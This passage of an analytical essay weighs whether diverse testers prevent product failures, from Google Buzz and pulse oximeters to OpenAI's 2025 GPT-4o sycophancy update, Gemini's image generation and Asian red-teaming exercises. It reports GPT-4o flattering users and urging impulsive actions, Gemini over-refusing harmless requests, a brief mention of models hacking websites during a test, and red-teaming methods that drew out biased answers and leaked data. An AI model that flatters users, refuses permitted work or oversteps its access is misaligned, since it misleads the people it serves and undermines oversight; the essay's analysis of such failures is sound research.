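But the gap is small. About 36 of the 169 young African men were in the quarter of annotators most similar to a model, compared with about 42 expected if the groups didn't differ. With ten groups, at least one would often fall that far short by chance. All four models were compared with the same people's ratings, so the agreement between models adds little evidence. The pattern also didn't hold when the profiles came from the fourth dataset, the one these annotators had worked on. In that case, the larger Llama model was more similar to the young African men than to eight of the nine other groups. A check against randomised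 scores gave a significant result, but it doesn't seem to test the gap between groups.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of 21 models are firmer evidence that models lean the same way. Shared training text, similar specifications or training on one another's output could explain this. Another possible cause is that annotators usually choose between answers written by models, which may leave out some values. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to a request in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

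When they then asked a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models adapted with any of four standard methods learned people's values better from the more varied sets. The methods worked poorly on the original answers in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, even though 21 models had written those answers and the dataset's organisers had worked hard to recruit varied annotators. A company that hires religious annotators but shows them only secular answers will learn little about what they would have preferred.

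## Product failures before chatbots

Outsiders can measure a released chatbot's leanings, but they rarely learn who tried it before release or what those people reported. The testing of some older products is better documented. Five older products often come up in arguments for more varied teams: a social network that exposed people's email contacts, a health app without period tracking, a video app that turned some left-handed people's recordings upside down, a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, and a medical sensor that is less reliable on dark skin. There is little evidence about how anyone tested these products, except for the social network and the medical sensor.

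| Product | Who tested it | Evidence about the testers | Missed or overruled? | Who exposed the failure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Buzz, 2010 | About 20,000 employees, perhaps some outsiders | Interviews with the product manager | Probably missed | Users and privacy campaigners, within days | Suggestions replaced automatic following |
| Apple Health, 2014 | Unknown | None | Unknown | Users and journalists | Apple announced period tracking in 2015 |
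| YouTube's iPhone uploads | Unknown, but nearly all the developers were right-handed | A Google blog post | Missed, by Google's account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google Photos, 2015 | Unknown | None | Unknown | The public | Google removed the label |
| Pulse oximeters | Manufacturers, on volunteers | Official guidance and company filings | Known for decades | Medical researchers | New US guidance, still a draft in October 2026 |

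### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, in February 2010. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Google had not adequately told people who joined that the contacts they emailed most would become public by default. Thousands of people complained about the exposure of their contacts, some of whom were ex-spouses, patients, students, employers or competitors.

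Soon after the launch, Buzz's product manager, Todd Jackson, told the BBC that feedback from 20,000 employees "isn't quite the same as letting Gmail users play with Buzz", according to ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*. Google had not even tried Buzz on its "Trusted Tester" network of employees' friends and relatives. In another interview, summarised in GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010), Jackson accepted that testing on employees had not been sufficient. His admission is better evidence than a journalist's guess, though too little testing was also a less embarrassing explanation than a deliberate decision to publish people's contacts.

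If one Gmail user in a thousand had a contact they needed to keep private, and Google's employees were no different, about 20 of the 20,000 testers would have had the problem. The chance that none did is roughly two in a billion. The number of testers therefore can't explain the failure, but the test's setting might. Before the launch, presumably only colleagues could see a tester's contacts. An employee hiding from a former husband was in no danger from him during the test and would have had to imagine the harm. Employees who perfectly matched Gmail's users would have had the same difficulty.

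Google's culture may have made the harm harder to imagine. In *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010), Lauren Weinstein, the founder of PRIVACY Forum, speculated that employees used to sharing information freely inside the company had overlooked how carefully other people keep parts of their lives separate. He reported noticing the risky defaults himself on launch day, after his first experiments with the product. He presumably differed from most of the employees in his long interest in privacy, which a demographic survey would not have shown.

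It remains unclear whether employees missed the problem or managers overruled them. According to an unnamed source in CNET's *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010), outsiders had also tried Buzz in Google's usability lab. CNET suggests that either nobody raised the issue, Google didn't ask the outsiders about privacy, or engineers dismissed the concern. eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* quotes Google's Bradley Horowitz calling the outcome "not something I would have wished for or predicted". That suggests Google missed the problem, although a senior manager may never hear a junior employee's warning. The bug reports that staff filed during the test would probably show whether anyone raised it.

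Commercial incentives could also explain the default, because a new social network is more attractive if it starts with a list of friends. The FTC also alleged, in a complaint Google settled without admitting a violation, that some people who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway. That fault didn't depend on who clicked the button, so a lack of variety among the testers is a poor explanation for it. Haste is a less likely cause because Google had worked on Buzz on and off for four years, according to TechRadar's *Google worked on Buzz for 4 years before launch*, though the last few months could still have been rushed.

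Within days, Google began suggesting people to follow instead of adding them automatically. EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, from the privacy group that took the matter to the FTC, notes that other people could still follow a user without asking. The 2011 settlement required a privacy programme and independent audits every two years for 20 years. Google itself seems to have responded with more dogfooding. The Next Web's *Google increasingly willing to eat its own dog food* (2010) reports that executives stressed that autumn how heavily staff tested new products. More staff testing would help if Google had tested Buzz too little, but not if employees were the wrong people to test it.

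### Apple Health, YouTube and Google Photos

Apple's Health app could record sodium, copper and selenium intake, and even falls, but not menstrual periods. Live Science's *Apple's Health App Tracks Almost Everything, Except Periods* repeats a Verge journalist's suggestion that Apple's mostly male workforce might be the reason. NBC Bay Area's *Apple's HealthKit* reports that "some believe" the mostly male executive team explains the oversight. Neither article identifies the people who designed or tested the app. A company's overall sex ratio is weak evidence about the makeup of one team, and a team with several women could still have left the feature out if its managers thought it unimportant.

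The Mary Sue's *Apple’s New Health App Tracks Everything But Your Period* raises another possible explanation, that Apple wanted to avoid predictions that might look like medical advice. This isn't entirely convincing, because an app can record dates without predicting anything. After the criticism began, the iOS 8.2 update improved Health but still left periods out, as Larson notes in *Why won’t Apple add period-tracking to its Health app?*. Apple almost certainly knew about the gap by then, so a blind spot can't explain the whole delay. In June 2015, Apple announced "reproductive health" tracking for release that autumn, according to MedCity News' *Apple discovers women, adds period tracking to HealthKit* (2015).

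When YouTube launched its upload app for iPhones, between 5% and 10% of videos arrived upside down, according to *You don't know what you don't know* (Bock and Welle, 2014). People usually turn a phone the other way when they hold it in the left hand, and the "almost exclusively right-handed developer team" had designed the app for right-handed use. Laszlo Bock ran Google's personnel department and Brian Welle led its research on staff, so they were well placed to know who worked there. However, they were also using the story to promote a workshop on unconscious bias, and they don't describe how the team tested the app.

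An earlier report, Search Engine Roundtable's *YouTube Capture* (2013), quotes a YouTube employee who called upside-down videos a "temporary issue" in version 1.4 of the Capture app, affecting videos shot with the record button on the left. If this was the same incident, the cause may have been a bug in one update rather than the original design. The upside-down videos in version 1.4 may equally have been a separate fault.

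Even if Bock and Welle are right about the cause, the case is weak evidence of biased hiring. About one person in ten is left-handed, so a randomly chosen team of ten has a 35% chance of having no left-handers. Wider testing would have caught the problem more reliably than changing the team. If 5% of ordinary people's uploads came out upside down, a hundred independent test uploads would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one. A right-handed tester told to hold the phone every way round would also have found the problem. Google's workshop made participants more aware of bias and more motivated to overcome it, but Bock and Welle give no evidence that the workshop reduced product faults.

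In 2015, Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", and Google responded by removing gorillas from its recognition software, according to a column in The Guardian Nigeria. The columnist adds that under 1% of Google's technical staff were Black, and wonders whether Black people in positions of influence could have prevented the failure. Perhaps they could have, if they had tried the product on their own photographs. But too few Black faces in the training images could produce the same error whoever wrote the code, and Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with engineers suggests that data often matters more than the programmer. Without any record of who tested the service or on which pictures, the link between this serious failure and the makeup of the team is only an assumption.

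### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The best recent evidence on its errors comes from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). The study tested five models that the National Health Service had supplied to people with covid at home. It compared their readings with analyses of arterial blood from 903 intensive-care patients in England, for a total of 11,018 pairs of measurements. The researchers measured skin tone with an instrument instead of guessing it from ethnicity, and recruited extra patients with darker skin.

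On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Even a small difference can matter because patients act on thresholds. People at home were supposed to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Someone with a true saturation of 92% who got a reading of 95% would do neither.

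With the worst oximeter model, readings stayed above 94% in 62% of cases where a darker-skinned patient's true saturation was 92% or lower, compared with 27% for lighter-skinned patients. Across the five models, such misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common with darker skin. Miss rates also varied greatly between models. The lowest rate for darker-skinned patients was 7.6%, well below the rate for lighter-skinned patients with the worst model. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker, as expected when readings are too high. All the patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may differ for people at home.

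The usual measure of accuracy can hide a difference like this. Manufacturing standards rely on the root mean square error:

A = √(average of (reading − true saturation)²)

Suppose an oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and average zero for lighter skin but 1.5 points too high for darker skin. A patient with a true saturation of 91% gets a reading above 94% if the error exceeds 3 points, which happens 7% of the time with lighter skin and 23% with darker skin. But in a test on ten people, two of them with darker skin, the root-mean-square error would be 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 if all ten had lighter skin. Recruiting more varied volunteers wouldn't reveal much if the manufacturer still reported only the overall figure. Martin and colleagues found that neither this measure nor the average error adequately reflected the difference in missed cases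 of low oxygen.

The problem lasted even though it was known. Researchers first reported it almost 40 years ago, according to an article by Lipnick and colleagues, summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. MedTech Dive reports that in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that pulse oximeter tests include at least ten people, at least two of them "darkly pigmented".

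Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University checked 767 summaries that accompanied FDA clearances of pulse oximeters. Of these, 412 were from before the FDA's 2013 guidance, 87 were from 2013 to 2015 and the rest were from later years, according to Healio's *Diversity in pulse oximeter clearance summaries increases after 2013 FDA guidance* (2025). Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* reports that 4.1% of the early summaries mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, and that the share since 2016 was still only 25%. These figures may exaggerate the neglect, because a summary can leave out a test that the manufacturer carried out.

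The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed testing the devices on at least 150 healthy people with a wide range of skin pigmentation. At least a quarter would have to come from each of three skin-tone groups, which means at least 38 people with the darkest skin instead of two. The FDA's advisers had also warned that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explain part of the difference in accuracy. The guidance is still only a recommendation, and the agency has not treated it as urgent. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only under the heading "Under Construction". By October 2026 it had moved up to the second tier of priorities, which the FDA intends to finish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

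Some manufacturers are already trying to address the problem. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for a processor that the company says it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence that an unrepresentative group allowed a failure. But that group was the test volunteers, not the engineers, and nobody has published the make-up of the teams that designed these oximeters. Engineers with darker skin might have pressed harder for a solution, but they would not have been the first to find the problem, since it was already in the medical literature.

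### Why a list of failures cannot prove the claim

Suppose that narrow teams make 800 of every 1,000 products, varied teams make the other 200, and 5% of each group's products fail badly. Narrow teams will have 40 failures and varied teams will have 10. Someone who collects only failures will find that narrow teams made 80% of the failed products, even though the make-up of a team had no effect on its failure rate. Checking for an effect also requires knowing how many products from each kind of team did not fail.

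A collection of public failures can't show how often varied or narrow teams prevent failures, because it leaves out the faults they catch before launch. If a left-handed tester notices an upside-down video before launch, the team fixes it and no newspaper reports it. The same is true when a narrow team catches a fault by testing carefully.

Writers also tend to ask about a team's make-up only when the failure suggests an answer. After Apple left out period tracking, people asked how many women worked there, but few would have asked that about an app that drained the battery. With Apple and Google Photos, commentators worked backwards from the people harmed to the people presumably missing from the team, so these cases aren't independent evidence that those people's absence caused the harm.

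Diverse teams can also build products that fail to attract some groups. Amsterdam's Digital City had a female founder and a team of men and women, but it attracted few women at first. Someone who knew only that result might well have guessed that the team was all male.

Case reports are still useful for showing how a failure can happen. If an app works in the right hand but not in the left, people who use their left hand will run into the fault, while others may never notice it. Buzz and the oximeters also suggest different remedies. Google apparently needed testers from outside the company, while patients with darker skin needed a regulator to act on what researchers already knew.

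### Women's inventions and women's health

A better test is to examine everything a group of people produced, whether or not it failed. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) did this in *Who do we invent for?* for US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They ran the title, abstract and opening summary of 441,504 patents through a National Library of Medicine program that identifies the subject of medical texts. The program marked each invention as focused on women, focused on men or neutral. One of the three describes the method in The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*.

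Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams. Koning and colleagues found this difference across decades and research areas, so it doesn't arise simply because women work in fields such as gynaecology. For majority-female teams, the figure was 18%, according to AFP. The larger effect in all-female teams is consistent with women having more influence on the choice of topic as their share of the team grows.

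Authority within the team may also matter. *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), an earlier version of the research, found that women-led teams were 26% more likely to focus on female health, and that the effect was stronger when the lead inventor was a woman than when women merely took part. A company that adds women to a team but lets the same men choose the projects might therefore see less change.

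The 35% is a relative difference. If 10% of all-male teams' patents concerned women's health, 13.5% of all-female teams' patents would, so most inventions by women would still be about something else. Women were 12.8% of US inventors receiving patents in 2020. If all-female teams produced that share of patents and all-male teams the rest, all-male teams would produce about five in six of the patents on women's health. Raising women's share to half, with the total number of patents unchanged, would increase the number on women's health by about 12%, assuming that the new inventors chose topics as the existing ones do.

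Other trends in the study are consistent with the finding. *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (Yirka, 2021) reproduces a figure showing that male inventors produced more inventions for men than for women. As women's patents increased over four decades, the overall gap shrank and at times reversed. The researchers estimate that the shortage of female inventors has resulted in thousands fewer inventions for women since 1976.

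That estimate holds only if the inventors' gender caused the difference, which patent records can't prove because people weren't randomly assigned to become inventors. Women who persisted in a mostly male profession may have cared more about women's health than other women would, or employers and funders may have steered them towards it. The researchers also inferred gender from inventors' names. If the errors were random, the true difference is probably larger than 35%, because mixing up some men's and women's patents would shrink the measured difference. And a patent's text shows what an invention is for, but not whether it reached or helped patients.

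The study also mostly concerns the choice of what to make. Apple's decision about period tracking was such a choice, but the upside-down videos were a fault in something YouTube already meant to build. McGill University's *Patently harmful* provides the closest finding on testing, reporting that female inventors were more likely to check whether an invention affects men and women differently, for example through side effects. Patents don't record whether these inventors also caught more faults before release.

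## Failures that testing of chatbots missed

Companies rarely publish what their testers said before a launch, but OpenAI did in 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how some testers noticed something odd and OpenAI decided to launch the update anyway. Other chatbot failures are less well documented.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

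The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI wanted to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Users' feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

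Changing how much weight each signal gets can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while users' feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.22 points. If the two signals have equal weight, it trails by 0.05. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, this change reduces the share of candid answers from 90% to 38%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI doesn't publish its weights, but a model can turn sycophantic in this way without any change in who rates its answers.

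OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. In a small A/B test, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers at OpenAI also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec thoroughly and also relied on their own judgement and taste.

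Some of the experts reported that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while, and its Model Spec discouraged it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the unease of a few experts, and launched the model.

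The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and it also encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

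Testers had therefore partly recognised the fault, and the people in charge had received a vague report of it. The clearest failure came at the last step, when OpenAI decided to launch, a decision the company now calls wrong.

### Why users' approval was misleading

The case counts against the idea that a product's testers should resemble its users. The actual users in the A/B test liked the model, and the people who sensed a problem were insiders whose job was to share the company's view of good behaviour. If OpenAI had replaced its experts with a representative sample of users and asked the same questions, it would have lost the only warning it had.

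The A/B test used the right people but relied on the wrong measures, namely thumbs up and down, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user might enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant, then three months later, after the test has ended, regret acting on it. Asking the same users again after several weeks could solve this, but a more varied sample might not.

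It is less clear how much weight the experts' hint deserved. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them felt uneasy, or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If testers have doubts about most updates, their doubts are a poor reason to stop any particular one. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so even its staff had few cases to learn from. A vague remark can also look more like a warning in hindsight than at the time.

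OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. This addresses the step that failed. The company also planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model early. These volunteers may well be more enthusiastic than the average user, and there is little reason to expect them to object to flattery.

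### Personal advice and people in crisis

In the same account, OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had seen much less of it a year earlier, so its tests may have gone out of date. By 2026, at least 24% of American adults were using chatbots for therapy or companionship, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), prepared for the United Nations.

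This looks like a failure at the first step. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking for code or a summary won't see how it responds to a person who is thinking of leaving their family. Red-teamers in the *STAR* comparison also rarely asked for advice, although many of the conversations that users flagged were about advice. However, OpenAI could also have learned from its own traffic that people were asking for advice, without hiring anyone new.

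Some of the people who ask chatbots for advice are in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may have an unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this would mean about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

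A company's staff would include very few such people. The table shows how many to expect in one week if employees were exactly like users.

| Group | Expected with signs of psychosis or mania | Chance of at least one | Expected with signs of suicidal planning | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 testers | 0.02 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 300 employees | 0.2 | 19% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 3,000 employees | 2.1 | 88% | 4.5 | 99% |
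| 500,000 users in an A/B test | 350 | Nearly 100% | 750 | Nearly 100% |

If a staff of 300 tested their own chatbot, probably none of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The chance of learning anything from the test is even lower, because an employee in crisis might avoid discussing it with a chatbot that colleagues monitor, and might not file a report afterwards. The table already assumes that the staff perfectly represents the users, so hiring such a staff wouldn't help.

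An A/B test of 500,000 people, 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, would include hundreds of people in crisis. But if everyone with signs of psychosis or mania switched from approving of the model to disapproving, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them might even approve more, because a person with a grandiose plan may be delighted when a chatbot endorses it. The test would therefore include these people but miss the harm to them, unless someone looked at their conversations separately.

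OpenAI's percentages are rough. The company notes that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 0.03% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.07% of users, about two-thirds of them wrongly. A detector could also miss many people who never mention their symptoms. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some people in any large population will be in crisis.

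For rare failures like these, specialists seem more useful than a broader sample of testers. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians wrote model answers for OpenAI, rated responses or advised on its approach. When clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations, they found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about severe mental illness, and 52% fewer about suicide or self-harm.

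OpenAI's automated grading was more favorable than the clinicians'. It rated 92% of the update's answers on severe mental illness acceptable, up from 27% for an earlier GPT-5, which means 89% fewer undesirable answers. The two results are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o and may have judged different conversations. Still, a company that relied only on automated grades might think it had nearly solved the problem. The clinicians were an imperfect standard too, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

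### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the old model as a friend they had lost. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

OpenAI's staff knew they were removing the model, but they probably didn't recognize that someone who talked to it every evening might grieve its loss. People who think of a model as software expect users to welcome a more capable replacement.

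The protest can't show how common that attachment was. By OpenAI's later estimate, only 0.15% of users were unusually attached to ChatGPT, but that is more than a million people, enough to dominate online forums even if most users hardly noticed the change. The episode also complicates the lesson of April, because the warmth people missed may be hard to separate from the agreeableness OpenAI had been trying to reduce. Giving users what they ask for could conflict with protecting them.

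### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people, then switched that feature off within about three weeks. *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes pictures that spread online, including America's Founding Fathers as Black men, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused to create pictures of white people.

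The feature was an attempt to correct an older bias in image generators, which learn from collections in which most people are white and most doctors, for example, are men. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone asking for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

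Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in the company's culture, while others saw a well-meant mistake. A stronger charge is that Google's staff are so politically alike that nobody saw the problem or dared to mention it.

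Google has confirmed that its tuning caused the faulty images and the refusals. Neither Raghavan, in his explanation, nor chief executive Sundar Pichai, in the published parts of his memo to staff, said who tested the feature, which requests they tried or whether anyone objected. The claim that staff politics were to blame is therefore a guess. Later measurements of political slant don't settle the question, since readers in one large experiment found Gemini's text answers the most neutral of those they saw.

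People of any political view can tell that a dark-skinned Nazi soldier is historically absurd, so the testers probably never saw such an image. They likely asked for football players and dog walkers but never for a German soldier in 1943. The critics' theory fits Gemini's refusals to depict white people better, because someone who worries about bias against white people is more likely to request a picture of a white family and notice the refusal.

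Even so, a checklist that covered historical scenes and every major ethnic group would probably have exposed both faults, no matter who ran the tests. Pichai promised better evaluations, red-teaming and launch procedures, which would make sense if testers had missed the faults. But he might have promised the same if someone had reported the problem and a manager had ignored it.

### Languages and places that testers overlook

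*AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, opens with OpenAI's decision to pause training on a model after its models had hacked other websites during a test. According to a summary in Jordan News, *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), Chandran argues that AI companies concentrate their safety work on wealthier, English-speaking countries. Two people could use the same chatbot and get different levels of protection because they speak different languages.

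One example concerns Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a statement to patients about what they had received intravenously, it replaced "antibiotics" with "insecticides". Only a tester who reads Tigrinya would notice these errors, so the failure could occur at either of the first two steps.

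Chandran's article, Jordan News and the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence all use this example, so it should count as only one piece of evidence. It also comes from machine translation, so a chatbot could do better or worse. The Panel reports more generally that the gap between widely used and neglected languages is not narrowing.

Testers can overlook users' purposes as well as their languages. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about AI in law, teaching and journalism. Practitioners in the Global South tended to use AI for more ambitious tasks, and where institutions were overstretched, it had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. A tester in California may assume a lawyer will check the chatbot's draft, and so never test what happens when no lawyer is available.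 Many of the interviewees in poorer regions nevertheless thought AI was good for their communities.

Messages that mix languages also cause problems. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) argues that many developers in the Global South rely on safety filters designed in English, while their users mix Hindi or Arabic with English.

Testers can also overlook a failure because their employer doesn't count it as a safety problem. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes "model risks", such as deception or help with cyberattacks, from "deployment risks", which depend on how and where people use a system. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring program that excludes informal workers and a translation tool that fails in an untested language. A model could pass every test for model risks and still cause these harms. Orembo accepts that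 model risks deserve attention but points out that few countries in the Global South belong to the network of government institutes that test for them.

Some of her examples are problems that no chatbot tester could fix. If a welfare office gives people no way to appeal an automated decision, a more diverse red team at the software company can't change that. Local knowledge also doesn't help if a company ignores it. The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* describes how Facebook's teams received at least fifteen warnings about its role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and prioritized other work. More testers who spoke Burmese might not have helped, because the company was already failing to act on the warnings it received.

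### Is English always the safest language?

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analyzed 1.9 million answers to harmful requests, from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. Safety tended to weaken outside English, but 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the languages with the least training text.

The usual measure, the share of harmful requests that succeed, mixes several causes. Koyejo's statistical model separates four: how robust the AI model is in general, how hard the request is to resist, how difficult the language is for AI models, and whether a particular request becomes more dangerous in a particular language. This last effect was strongest for physical harms such as theft and weapons. Some of the most extreme results came from test questions that native speakers confirmed were severely mistranslated.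 A company that translates its English tests by machine could therefore find failures that no real user would encounter, and miss real ones.

An AI model might also look safe in a language because it understands too little of it to give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. Tests that measure only safety would then make the model appear safest for the users it serves worst.

### Singapore's multi-country red-teaming

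The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran one of the few large exercises with testers from many countries. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts it among the largest public red-teaming exercises so far. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, met in late 2024. More than 300 other people took part online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in a language from their own country.

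Before the contest, experts from each of the nine countries named the biases that concerned them most. Experts from only three countries put race or ethnicity in their top three, while those from five included prejudice about someone's home region. The Indian experts also listed caste, and the South Korean experts listed physical appearance. A test based on American categories could miss bias about region, caste and appearance, however varied its red-teamers are.

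In half a day, the teams drew out 1,335 biased answers, about 30 per red-teamer, even though IMDA had told them to act like ordinary users instead of attackers. A single message was enough in 86.1% of cases. Questions that invited flattering stereotypes worked especially well, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Some of the results depend on a broad definition of bias, though. IMDA also gives the example of asking which Chinese city is the richest, which economic data could at least partly answer.

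Answers in regional languages made up 69.4% of the total, which IMDA takes as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English. But it doesn't report how many attempts failed in each language, and it acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) records that the teams from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore found it easier to get harmful answers in English, while the other five found it easier in their own languages. English is widely used in education or business in at least three of those four countries, so testers may have been better at attacking a model in a language they knew well.

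According to the University of Tokyo's report, each country sent five red-teamers to the contest and one annotator, who checked the answers the team submitted, so the figure of 1,335 depends heavily on the judgement of nine annotators. The most effective method was to make a model choose from a short list of biased options, which ordinary users seldom do. The Chinese team noticed models overcorrecting, for example by claiming without evidence that women are much better than men at science and engineering. This resembles the fault in Gemini's images, and testing only for prejudice against disadvantaged groups could miss it.

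The two reports differ on which versions of the models the teams tested. IMDA lists a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while the Japanese participants list one with 1 billion, which would be far weaker. The summary also doesn't break the results down by model, so readers can't tell how any one company's safeguards performed. No Western team did the same task, so the exercise doesn't show that other testers would have missed these faults.

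Singapore repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, this time to test whether AI apps would reveal data they were supposed to protect. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the apps tended to leak data faster in languages they had not been adapted to. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English, but the same app revealed it at the first simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single example from a simulated app, and IMDA had not yet published the full results.

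The 2026 exercise also found that an app could refuse a request once and reveal the data when someone repeated it. If an app leaks data in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, a tester has a 10% chance of seeing the leak in one attempt and a 65% chance in ten. A Khmer speaker who tested the app only once could therefore miss a leak that an English speaker would find by repeating the request.

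## Attempts to bring in more people

In Singapore's red-teaming exercises, people from many countries looked for faults, but the organisers set the task and the companies decided what to fix. Other projects have involved outsiders earlier, while a model's intended behaviour is still undecided. These projects belong to a tradition much older than chatbots, called participatory design, in which people help to make a product that they will use or that will affect them.

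### Cardboard computers in Scandinavian newspapers

In the early 1980s, computers were about to change newspaper layout, and typographers feared for their jobs and skills. Scandinavian unions had learned from earlier projects that only accepting or rejecting machines designed elsewhere gave them little influence. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union therefore joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark to design better ones, in a project called UTOPIA that began in 1981. Technical descriptions meant little to the typographers, so the researchers built mock-ups, including an empty cardboard box labelled as a laser printer. The typographers acted out their work with these and noticed what was missing.

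Participatory design has had two aims ever since. One is to get better information, because people know things about their work that they can't easily explain to a designer. The other is to give those people a share in decisions, because they will have to live with the result. A project can achieve one aim without the other, since a company can learn a great deal from people without letting them decide anything, and people can vote on a question they know little about.

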